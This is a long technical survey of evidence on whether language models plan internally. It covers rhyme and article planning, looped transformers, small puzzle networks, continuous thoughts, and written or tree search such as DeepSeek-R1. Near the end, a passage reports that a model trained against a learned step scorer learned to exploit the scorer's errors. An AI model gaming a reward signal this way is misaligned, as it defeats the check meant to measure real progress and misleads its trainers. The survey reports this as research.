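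The features also suggest how Qwen 3-14B rhymes the second line of a couplet with the first. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that mark the end of a line of verse become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme information is. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular word appeared a little earlier and helped set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

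*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses another strict definition of planning. A feature has to correspond to a specific future word, and suppressing the feature early has to remove that word and change both the next token and at least one other token before the word. By this definition, Gemma-2-2B didn't plan when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", because the features for "habit" had a causal effect only immediately before the model wrote the word.

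The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for that "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and so left out the rule. In other parts of similar programs, the model chose each token as it came to it.

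| Study | Models | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Steering changes the rhyme, and earlier words lead up to it | Some planning in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen 3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | A feature changes the rhyme, and the new words make it more likely | The first part in larger models, little sign of the second |
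| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a future word early removes it and changes the words before it | Not in the carrot couplet, sometimes in code |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues accept steering at whichever position works best, usually the last word of the first line. Steering there could simply change the rhyme word that the model looks up when it reaches the end of the next line. When they steered at the line break instead, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. *Where's the Plan?* didn't test Gemma 2, so the results largely agree on the models that both studies cover.

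The two studies disagree about whether the Qwen 3 models' earlier words lead up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues find that they do, while Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of it. One test removes the first line to see what the remaining words suggest by themselves. The other keeps pushing the model towards the new rhyme to see whether the new words add anything to that push. A weak form of preparation could show up in the first test but not the second.

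### Planning one word ahead

The evidence is more consistent over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen 3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it should. Its activations contained features for "accountant", and switching them off made "an" less likely.

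Amplifying the same features helped the mid-sized models, which often got the article wrong. These models sometimes had the information they needed but didn't use it. In a similar counting task, they could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the model chooses the article by treating "an accountant" as a single unit, because larger models also get the verb right in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", which is much harder to see as one unit. They also checked whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly. When they held the other features fixed, most of its effect on "an" disappeared, so the feature works largely through intermediate features that select the article.

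Maar and colleagues found the same behaviour in all 23 models they tested. When they steered a model at the end of a question towards a noun that takes "a", the model used "an" less often, even though it had not yet written the noun.

### Storing a goal and working towards it

The number of tokens between a plan and its result doesn't show how many steps the planning took. The model can choose "rabbit" eight tokens ahead because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits with a carrot, without first working out the words in between. Each later forward pass can then use the stored rhyme to choose one more word. In the star graph, the answer is only one token away, but the model has to trace several edges in order before answering.

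The rhyme experiments show that some models store a goal and that changing the goal changes what they write. This at least partly meets two of the requirements for an inner optimisation loop. Nobody has shown that these models compare several complete second lines within a forward pass, or that a draft of the line improves from one layer to the next. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it may have considered two endings, but considering two words is much less than searching over whole lines.

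Path-finding provides better evidence of a repeated calculation. In the small transformer, attention moved back along the path over successive layers, and the larger models' errors fit a backward chain that stopped too early. Working backwards involves no choice between branches, so the network can follow edges without scoring candidates or measuring how good its current answer is. It can therefore iterate towards a goal without minimising a loss.

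Broader tests of models that answer immediately can't establish how many steps ahead they plan either. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing any reasoning, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. He estimated that the length of problem models could solve half the time had been doubling about every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so they are rough. A problem that takes a person a few minutes may also require a lot of recall but only a few sequential steps, so models could improve on this measure without planning further ahead.

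Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning in text, as in the star graph. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from the correct word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it might gain more from planning. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, generally showed stronger signs of planning than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned in code, but less well than the instruction-tuned version. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, so they support the idea only indirectly.

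## Whether repeating a transformer's layers makes it plan

A standard language model runs its layers once per token, so it has to stop after the last layer even if it has traced only half of a path. A looped transformer can run the same layers again. If planning is repeated computation until some loss is low, extra loops should let the model solve problems that need longer plans.

### How the loop works

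Most large looped language models have three parts:

1. Input layers run once and turn the text into vectors, written *e*.
2. A block of layers with one set of weights runs repeatedly. Each time, it takes the current state *h* and the input *e* and produces the next state, hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, e).
3. Output layers run once and turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

In 2025 Jonas Geiping and co-workers introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two input layers, a repeated block of four layers and two output layers. With 32 loops, roughly the average in training, each token passes through 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model wouldn't depend on one count.

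A loop with a single number shows why the input has to be added on every pass through the block. Suppose each pass replaces the state *h* with 0.25*h* + *e*, where *e* is the input. If *e* is 3, the state goes from 0 to 3, 3.75 and 3.94, and settles at 4. If *e* is 6, it settles at 8, so the result depends on the input. If *e* were added only at the start, each later pass would just multiply the state by 0.25, and it would shrink towards 0 whatever the input. If the multiplier were 1 and *e* were added every time, the state would grow forever.

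Real networks have similar problems. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) fed the input to a small looped language model only at the start, and 12.4% of tokens reached a stable state within the allowed number of loops. When they added the input on every loop, 99.7% did.

The model also needs a rule for when to stop. It can run a fixed number of loops, stop when its prediction barely changes, or learn when to stop. In adaptive computation time, a method from 2016, the network outputs a halting probability on each loop and stops once these probabilities add up to 1.

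This method can prevent a network from learning to use its loops. Sapunov (2026) found this in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, which trained a network to solve Sudoku puzzles. With the usual starting weights, the halting probability is about 0.5, so the network stops after two loops. Only 4 of 13 training runs learned to solve a useful share of the puzzles, although three of the failures also lacked the extra memory tokens that this design needs. Most of the failed settings that Sapunov retried with an initial probability of about 0.05 succeeded. A looped model may therefore stop early because it never learned during training to use more steps, even though they would help.

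### What repeated layers can compute

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute anything outside the complexity class TC⁰. In 2025 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much more it can compute if its layers are looped and it also has padding, blank tokens that serve as working space. The table assumes their idealised form of attention and, for the looped networks, a polynomial amount of padding.

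| Computation allowed for an input of length *n* | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers | Problems in TC⁰ |
| Loops in proportion to log *n* | Problems in TC¹, including graph connectivity |
| Loops in proportion to a power of log *n* | Problems in NC, which parallel computers can solve very quickly |
| Polynomially many loops or written tokens | Problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

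Loops are therefore most efficient on problems that split into parallel parts. Path-finding is one of these, because each loop can double the distance covered. Other problems in P, such as computing the output of a large logic circuit with many layers of gates, seem to need their steps done one after another. A looped transformer would probably need many loops to solve them, and a chain of thought would probably need many tokens. Even polynomially many loops are probably not enough for classical planning in general.

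There is some evidence that training can find weights that make good use of loops. In 2025 Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that a transformer with *k* layers looped *L* times nearly matched one with *kL* separate layers on addition, multi-step lookup and mathematics problems. This suggests that many reasoning tasks don't need different weights at every step, but it doesn't show that the repeated steps form a plan.

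### Which of the tests require planning

Researchers have tested looped transformers on many tasks that they describe as reasoning. Some of these involve no choice of actions at all.

| Task | What the model has to do | Whether it requires planning |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Follow a given series of relations from one fact to the next | No, because the route is given |
| Sudoku, N-Queens, graph colouring | Find values that satisfy every constraint | It may require search, but the order of the moves doesn't matter |
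| Mazes | Choose a route to the exit | Yes |
| Independent tool calls | Call software functions that don't affect each other | Very little |
| Dependent tool calls | Order the calls so that each one has the results it needs | Yes, though the plans are short |
| School mathematics problems | Choose a few calculations and carry them out | Sometimes, but familiar patterns are often enough |

Mazes and dependent tool calls are therefore the most relevant tests. The other tests can still show whether a network learned a procedure it can repeat, which is one part of a planning loop.

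### Following a chain of facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. An ordinary transformer may have stored the second fact only in its early layers, which have already run by the time it has retrieved "John Lennon". A looped transformer can go through those layers again.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Five per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-step question. An ordinary eight-layer transformer couldn't answer any two-step questions built from these facts, however long it trained. A model that ran four layers twice, using the same amount of computation, learned to answer them.

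They then trained models on longer chains, adding one more step each time accuracy reached 95%. A model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 steps, and could follow chains of up to 17 when run for more loops after training. For a model with eight loops, the figures were 16 and 24.

Learning was slow at first and then very fast. One model took more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four steps, then needed very few more updates to master chains of up to 19. In experiments on star graphs, Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between discovering a method and executing it.

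Running the loop for too long made the answers worse, an effect researchers call overthinking. For both short and long chains, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor rose with each loop and then fell. Unlike in the one-number example, feeding the input back in on every loop didn't solve the problem.

Kohli and colleagues also tested a common halting rule, which stops the loop when the prediction barely changes. It often stopped too early, while the prediction was still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring a confident prediction, and the number of loops then increased with the length of the chain. Similarly, a longer branch on the star graph takes more distance sweeps to settle.

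This is good evidence that the network has learned a procedure that it repeats. But the question supplies every relation in order, so the network only has to work out where a given route leads, while a planner also has to choose the route.

### Larger language models

Huginn does much better with more loops, up to a point. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) measured its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before any further training. It solved none with 4 loops, 12.8% with 8, 24.4% with 16 and 25.6% with 32. Geiping and co-workers had trained it with about 32 loops on average, so stopping after 4 is a bit like removing most of the layers from an ordinary model. The low score shows that the computation was unfinished, but not whether it involved planning.

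In 2025, Rui-Jie Zhu and co-workers introduced Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The models use up to four loops and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and co-workers reported that they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Looping didn't increase how many facts the weights could store, but it helped the models combine facts. Performance fell when the models ran more loops than in training.

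Comparing models by number of parameters favours looped models, because *N* loops take roughly *N* times as much training computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that, to compare fairly, the larger Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of about 112 billion.

Gao and colleagues report that their Loopie models, which run each layer twice before going on to the next, substantially outperform ordinary models with the same training budget. But they matched the budgets by training time, and the larger Loopie does about 1.4 times as much computation per token in its main layers as the ordinary model. It takes no longer to train because it uses the hardware more efficiently. Running each layer twice can improve a language model, but it is very different from running a loop until a plan is good enough.

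Tool calling comes closer to planning. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) fine-tuned looped versions of two small language models on the same examples as the originals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | With loops | OLMo-2-1B | With loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, one function available | 29.8 | 43.5 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
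| One call, several functions available | 28.5 | 40.5 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Several calls to one function | 14.0 | 31.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| Several calls, several functions | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Popescu and colleagues conclude that loops help most with tasks that combine several calls. The results fit this only loosely, because scores on the hardest combination barely improved, while Llama gained almost 14 points on the simplest task. The calls in this benchmark also don't depend on each other. Converting the models into looped ones involved further training on text, which may account for some of the gains.

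A second benchmark, NESTful, contains calls that need the results of earlier calls. The larger Ouro model succeeded on 37.1% of these tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 34.5% for the released version of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with about three times as many parameters. That is a good result for Ouro, but the two models had different training data. Qwen3-4B scored only 6.3% after the same fine-tuning as Ouro, yet its released version scored 29.2%, so this fine-tuning evidently didn't suit Qwen. The gap between the fine-tuned models therefore exaggerates the benefit of looping.

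### Replacing written steps with loops

In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared loops with written reasoning more directly. They inserted 150 blank positions between a question and its answer and ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over these positions six times. They divided the positions into six blocks and trained the model so that each block would match one step of a written solution.

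On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached 70.0%, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 38.3% for answering straight away. The thinking phase took 133 milliseconds per problem instead of 339. When trained without the written steps as targets, the looped model still reached 63.3%.

The next table shows the effect of the number of loops. The middle column gives results for separate models, each trained with the number of loops shown. The last column gives results for one model, trained with six loops and then stopped early.

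| Loops | Accuracy of a model trained with this number | Accuracy of the six-loop model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A seventh loop lowered the six-loop model's accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. At two and three loops, the model trained with six loops did far better than those trained with fewer, using the same amount of computation at run time. Some of the benefit of looping therefore comes from what the weights learn during training, as in the third account of planning.

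Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models are an extreme case of this. They first make a complete prediction with an ordinary transformer, then refine it with a loop that runs until it reaches a fixed point. After training on text, the transformer did almost all of the loop's work in its first prediction, which was so close to the fixed point that removing the loop hardly affected performance. With no loop at run time, a 140-million-parameter Attractor Model did at least as well as Parcae, another looped model of the same size, running eight loops.

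### Small networks that solve puzzles

Some striking results come from tiny networks. Guan Wang and co-workers introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, a slow one intended for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. An outer loop feeds the state back in up to 16 times, and training compares the answer with the correct one each time. Trained on about 1,000 examples per task, HRM solved 55.0% of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 74.5% of hard mazes.

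HRM also did well for its size on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules must be inferred from a few examples. In 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured a score of 32% on its hidden puzzles, then changed parts of the model to find out what mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size scored within about 5 points of the two-part design. The outer loop improved the score a lot, especially when it was used during training. Most of the performance came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles, and training on other puzzles added fairly little. HRM's success is therefore evidence that repeated refinement helps, but not that its supposed hierarchy of planning and detail does.

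Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, keeps the outer loop and drops the hierarchy. A single two-layer network updates a proposed answer and a separate set of working notes. The best version for Sudoku, with 5 million parameters, solved 87.4% of the puzzles. A 7-million-parameter version with attention solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles and 85.3% of the mazes.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad replaced TRM's set number of inner updates with a solver that looks for a fixed point. The results depended heavily on size.

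| Network | Sudoku solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million parameters | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention, 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM enlarged to 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed-point version, 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Fixed-point version, 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Solving for a fixed point helped the larger network a lot and hurt the smaller one. The maze scores are the best evidence in this group for planning by repetition, because solving a maze requires choosing a route, but they don't show how the networks find that route. A network could fill in dead ends until only one corridor is left, work out distances outward from the exit, or improve a rough path.

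Sapunov's Sudoku network is simpler still, with a single repeated layer and 3.2 million parameters. One version, trained with at most 18 steps, solved 52% of new puzzles at step 18 and 66% at step 36, then fell to 64% and stayed there up to step 63. Training had penalised this version for using many steps, so it normally stopped after about 11. Other versions improved by only 4 to 6 points and levelled off by step 28. Some of the first version's 14-point gain may therefore be accuracy that the penalty had suppressed.

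That network had trained on 3.83 million puzzles. When Sapunov trained the same design on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, it solved every training puzzle but at most 8.1% of new ones, so a network that repeats its layers can evidently still memorise answers.

### What changes from one loop to the next

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models: Huginn, the smaller Ouro, Parcae and a Llama model with added loops. They ran each one for 128 loops on GSM8K problems and measured how far every layer's output was from its final value. The outputs settled quickly in three of the models, but kept drifting in Ouro, which doesn't feed the input back in.

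In the models that settle, each layer's output approaches its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle in every loop. For example, one layer might turn *h* into 0.5h + 1 and the next might halve the result. Starting from 0, the first layer's output goes 1, 1.25, 1.31 and approaches 4/3, while the second layer's output goes 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and approaches 2/3. Once these outputs settle, each loop takes the state from 2/3 to 4/3 and back.

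Each loop also tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer. Layers that move information between tokens come at similar points in the block, the middle layers produce the representations most useful to a probe, and the later layers sharpen the next-token prediction. In Ouro, the early layers of each new loop partly undo the prediction that the previous loop sharpened. Huginn's attention pattern differs, but its representations became more useful over the first ten loops or so before levelling off.

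A model that repeats its layers could be applying the same operations to an improving plan, or it could simply be processing the same question several times. In 2025 Wenquan Lu and co-workers searched Huginn for intermediate results that appear in early loops and lead to the final answer in later ones. They found only limited evidence of this on arithmetic problems.

### Settling down and getting better

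A loop can converge, meaning that its state changes less and less, without its answer improving. Suppose the correct answer is 5, the state h starts at 4, and each step replaces h with 0.5h + 1. The state goes from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching 2, so the changes shrink while the answer moves further from 5.

| Loops done | State | Change in the last loop | Distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
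| 0 | 4 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

The state converges on 2 while the answer gets worse. Every process that converges has some number that falls on every loop, as the distance from 2 does here. Finding such a number inside a network is no evidence of an inner objective unless the number also measures progress towards the goal of the task.

A loop can also converge without following the gradient of any loss. Its update is a plain gradient step only if the parts of the state influence each other symmetrically, meaning that a small change in one number affects a second exactly as much as the same change in the second affects the first. Nothing in the design of these looped models guarantees this symmetry. The distance sweeps on the star graph lack it, since B2's estimate affects B1's but not the other way round, but they still find the route.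 A looped transformer could therefore plan without doing gradient descent, but convergence alone can't show that it is planning.

Researchers disagree about whether looped models should converge. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 loops, varying mainly the multiplier that carries the state from one loop to the next, like the 0.25 in the first example. With a multiplier of 0.25, predictions stayed about equally good far beyond 16 loops, but with a multiplier of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. Stability keeps extra loops from making predictions worse, but once the state has settled, more loops can't improve it. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

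### Whether loops consider alternatives

Takashiro and colleagues take the opposite approach and train the loop to keep exploring. They read an answer from the network after every loop. Normal training would compare the last answer with a correct solution. Their method, Best-of-Depth, uses only the loop whose answer came closest:

loss = min(L₁, L₂, …, L₁₆)

Here L₁ is the training loss of the answer after the first loop, and so on. If a problem has several correct solutions, the network can produce one at loop 7 and another at loop 12 without a penalty. Normal training doesn't reward this, and training every loop on the same solution discourages it.

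They tested this on two puzzles. In N-Queens, the network has to add five queens to a 10×10 board that already has five, so that no two attack each other. In graph colouring, it has to give each node one of three colours so that connected nodes have different colours. The table shows the results after 64 loops, four times as many as in training.

| What training compared with a correct solution | N-Queens problems solved | N-Queens solutions found | Graph colourings found |
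|---|---|---|---|
| The last answer | 81.1% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| All the answers, averaged | 82.0% | 49.9% | 15.2% |
| The best answer | 99.0% | 91.0% | 72.2% |

On the colouring task, the network had solved almost every graph by loop 16, and further loops mostly produced additional solutions. Its state also kept changing more than the normally trained network's. In one example with six possible colourings, it found all six, while the normally trained one found two.

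The network could also find solutions that weren't in its training data. When Takashiro and colleagues supplied only one colouring for each training graph, it found 29.4% of the others. A normally trained network found 13.5%, or 25.4% when it ran several times from different starting points with the same total number of loops. The advantage over these repeated runs was small, but it grew when the training data included more colourings.

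In these experiments the network goes through alternative answers one after another, and a separate program checks them. A problem counts as solved if any of the 64 answers is correct. The network doesn't compare its answers or choose among them, so it does only the proposing part of a search, like the language model in LLM-Modulo.

The gains were smaller on programming problems. Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Huginn with Best-of-Depth, then generated programs at six loop counts. At least one program was correct for 37.8% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 34.8% after normal fine-tuning, a difference of five problems.

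### Continuous thoughts and parallel branches

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and co-workers published in 2024, could make a model's reasoning more like a tree search. After each forward pass, it feeds the final layer's vector at the last position back in as the next input, in place of a written token. Hao and co-workers call these vectors continuous thoughts. A continuous thought can blend several possible next steps, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it writes a token.

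Coconut trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by gradually replacing the steps of written solutions with continuous thoughts. The ProsQA test gives the model a network of statements such as "every X is a Y" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. GPT-2 answered 97.0% of these questions correctly with Coconut, compared with 77.5% with written reasoning. On GSM8K, where there is less need to explore, it scored 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with written reasoning.

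Hao and colleagues claimed that the thoughts carry out something like a breadth-first search. When they made the model switch back to text after one thought, its probabilities were spread over several possible next steps, and after two thoughts they were more concentrated. But any model that is unsure of the next step spreads its probabilities this way, whether or not it is following several branches.

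In theory, a continuous thought can hold many branches at once. In 2025 Hanlin Zhu and co-workers constructed a two-layer transformer whose thought is the sum of the vectors for all the graph nodes reached so far. Each step adds the neighbours of those nodes. According to Fan and colleagues, the transformer can decide whether a target is reachable with a number of thoughts proportional to the size of the graph, while written steps could require a number proportional to the square of that size.

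However, a set of reached nodes contains less information than a search tree. On the three-branch star graph, the first thought would contain A1, B1 and C1, and the third would contain every node, including the target B3. But the sum would not show that the route to B3 began with B1. ProsQA only tests which target is reachable, so a model can answer without the route. To choose a first move, the model would have to work backwards from the target or store each branch separately.

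Later tests have cast doubt on whether trained language models use this ability. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering Coconut's continuous thoughts changed the answers little, whereas altering written steps changed them a lot. Models trained with Coconut also relied on accidental patterns in the questions. In 2026, Michael Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on continuous thoughts with language models that were given them later. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once. The others used shortcuts or settled on a single candidate.

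Fan and colleagues found that their looped model held some information about alternative solutions. When a problem had a valid solution other than the reference solution in the data set, the model gave that solution's numbers higher probabilities than random numbers, though lower than the reference solution's numbers. This doesn't show that the model worked through both solutions and compared them.

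### Applying the four tests to looped transformers

Looped transformers do best on the first test, which is whether the activations contain a candidate plan. TRM is designed to store a complete proposed answer, which for mazes is a route. Fan and colleagues recovered about 71% of the reference solution's tokens from their model's final state. But that state was trained on exactly those tokens, so the result may show only that the model learned to reproduce them.

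To pass the second test, some part of the network has to score the candidate against a goal. HRM and TRM come close, because their halting rules are trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. But this score only affects when the loop stops. It doesn't guide how the next iteration changes the answer, so it works like the loss in a blind search that checks each route after finding it.

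Accuracy usually rises over successive loops, as the third test requires, at least up to the number used in training. But nobody has shown that the loops optimise a measure of plan quality. Accuracy on Sudoku and multi-hop tasks can rise because each loop applies another round of learned rules. On ordinary text, the loop may hardly be needed after training.

The fourth test has the least evidence. Researchers changed a plan in the activations of the Sokoban network, which also repeats its layers, and the agent followed the new plan. A looped transformer that solves mazes would suit the same experiment, since it has a position for every square. Researchers could move the exit in its activations while leaving the input unchanged, then check whether the route changes over the next few loops. However, if the network receives the original maze again on every loop, it might restore the old exit.

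## Whether written reasoning is a planning loop, and what tree search adds

A language model that writes a chain of thought runs a loop, as a looped transformer does. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the loop goes through the text and needs no change to the network's design.

### Search moves in a chain of thought

Suppose a model has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number once. This trace is invented, but reasoning models (language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer) produce similar text.

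| Text the model writes | Move |
|---|---|
| Try 8 + 8 = 16. That leaves 4, 7 and 16. | Propose |
| 16 + 7 = 23, with 4 left over. That gives 27 or 19, not 24. | Look ahead and check |
| Go back to the start. | Backtrack |
| 4 × 6 = 24, so 7, 8 and 8 have to make 6. | Work backwards from the goal |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1, and 7 − 1 = 6. | Propose |
| 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 24, and each number appears once. | Check |
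| The answer is 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8). | Stop |

The text serves as the search's memory. The abandoned branch stays in the model's input, so the model can avoid repeating it or return to it later. But nothing ensures that the search is thorough, and here the model drops 8 + 8 after trying one continuation. A program could try every way of combining the four numbers two at a time, since there are at most 3,888.

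The puzzle also shows how hard it is to find a good loss for partial solutions. The final check is exact, but it applies only to a complete answer. The partial result 23 is only 1 away from the target, but that branch is a dead end, while 8 ÷ 8 = 1 seems to lead away from 24. A loop that always kept the closest partial result would get stuck, like the gradient planner at the wall.

### Training on written searches

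Most solutions that people publish leave out the failed attempts. In 2024 two groups trained transformers on text that included them.

Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained Searchformer on records of searches by A*, a classical algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to choose which state to expand next. They then trained it further on its own shorter searches. It found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new, small Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*.

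Kanishk Gandhi and co-workers tested a method they called Stream of Search on Countdown, the number game mentioned earlier. A model trained on complete searches, including the mistakes, solved about 51% of new problems, compared with about 26% for a model trained only on the correct steps. After further training on its own successes, the first model also solved some problems that none of the programs used to generate its training data could solve.

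These results suggest that a model can learn to search in text, but a later experiment complicates that interpretation. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers on mazes paired with records of A* searches on unrelated mazes. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Writing out a search can therefore improve the answer even when the search is unrelated to the problem, perhaps because the extra tokens provide more computation.

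### Search outside the model or inside its output

Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and co-workers introduced in 2023, leaves the language model unchanged and has an ordinary program run the search. As *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes the method, the model proposes several next steps at each node and rates how promising each one is. The program then uses breadth-first or depth-first search to decide where to continue.

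In the game of making 24, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with one chain of thought and 74% of the time with a tree search that kept the five best partial solutions at each level, but the tree search used far more computation. When GPT-4 instead generated a hundred separate chains, which took roughly as many tokens as the tree search, at least one chain was correct for 49% of the problems. Tree search was therefore still about 25 points better for a similar number of tokens.

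Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both a search run outside the model and a search that the model writes out itself. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, called MAV, on board games in text form. Given a position, MAV can list the legal moves with their values and write out the position that follows a move, so it provides both the world model and the value estimates.

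The outside search used a version of AlphaZero's tree search with MAV in place of the rules of the game. If MAV produced text the program couldn't read, the program gave that node the worst possible value and avoided it.

| Player | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2,923 |
| MAV with 100 simulations per move | 2,988 |
| MAV with 500 | 3,131 |
| MAV with 2,000 | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its strongest setting, 2 seconds per move | 3,474 |

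The ratings are mainly useful for comparing the rows with each other, because MAV with search would be too slow for the fast games the scale is based on. They still show that a learned world model can be accurate enough to support a deep search, at least in chess.

For the internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to write out a whole tree. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how far to look ahead. The model writes the resulting positions, evaluates them and passes the values back to the root, assuming each player picks the best reply. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and larger trees led to stronger play. In one position, MAV's first estimate ranked the wrong move highest, but by writing out the search it found the only winning move.

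Schultz and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two kinds of search at equal compute. The largest internal search they tested considered four moves at each position and looked two moves ahead, which is about 20 positions, while the outside search ran up to 2,000 simulations. Internal search is at a disadvantage for large searches because the written tree has to fit in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models discover search by themselves, because people built the training trees with the help of a chess engine.

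### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek tried to improve reasoning both with and without tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the successful method, which used no tree. A model called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward for correct final answers in the right format, but not for particular intermediate steps.

The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

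advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If checking and backtracking lead to correct answers more often, this can teach the model to use them even though nobody has programmed a search procedure.

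During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly at one point. That word alone is weak evidence of backtracking, but the higher accuracy shows that the longer reasoning as a whole was useful.

DeepSeek's attempt with Monte Carlo tree search divided answers into steps and used a value network to guide the search. The answers it found then served as training data for the next round. This ran into two problems:

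- **Too many branches.** Three chess moves with 30 options each allow 27,000 sequences, but three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow a million billion. DeepSeek limited how far each node could extend, which could leave the search stuck on poor solutions.
- **Unreliable values.** AlphaGo improved because its value network kept getting better, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this for text.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps with a learned scorer. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scorer's errors. DeepSeek cautions that these failures don't prove the methods can't work. It accepts that tree search can improve answers at run time with an already trained value network, but it failed to reproduce the cycle of search and training that made AlphaZero strong.

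A comment under the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs* suggests a more general reason, based on where the improvement comes from. AlphaZero searches over an exact simulator, so every search can reveal something new about the game. A language model that trains on its own longer thinking gets no new information about the world and only learns to reach the same conclusions with less computation. By that reasoning, DeepSeek's successful method had an advantage because its answer checker supplied outside information.

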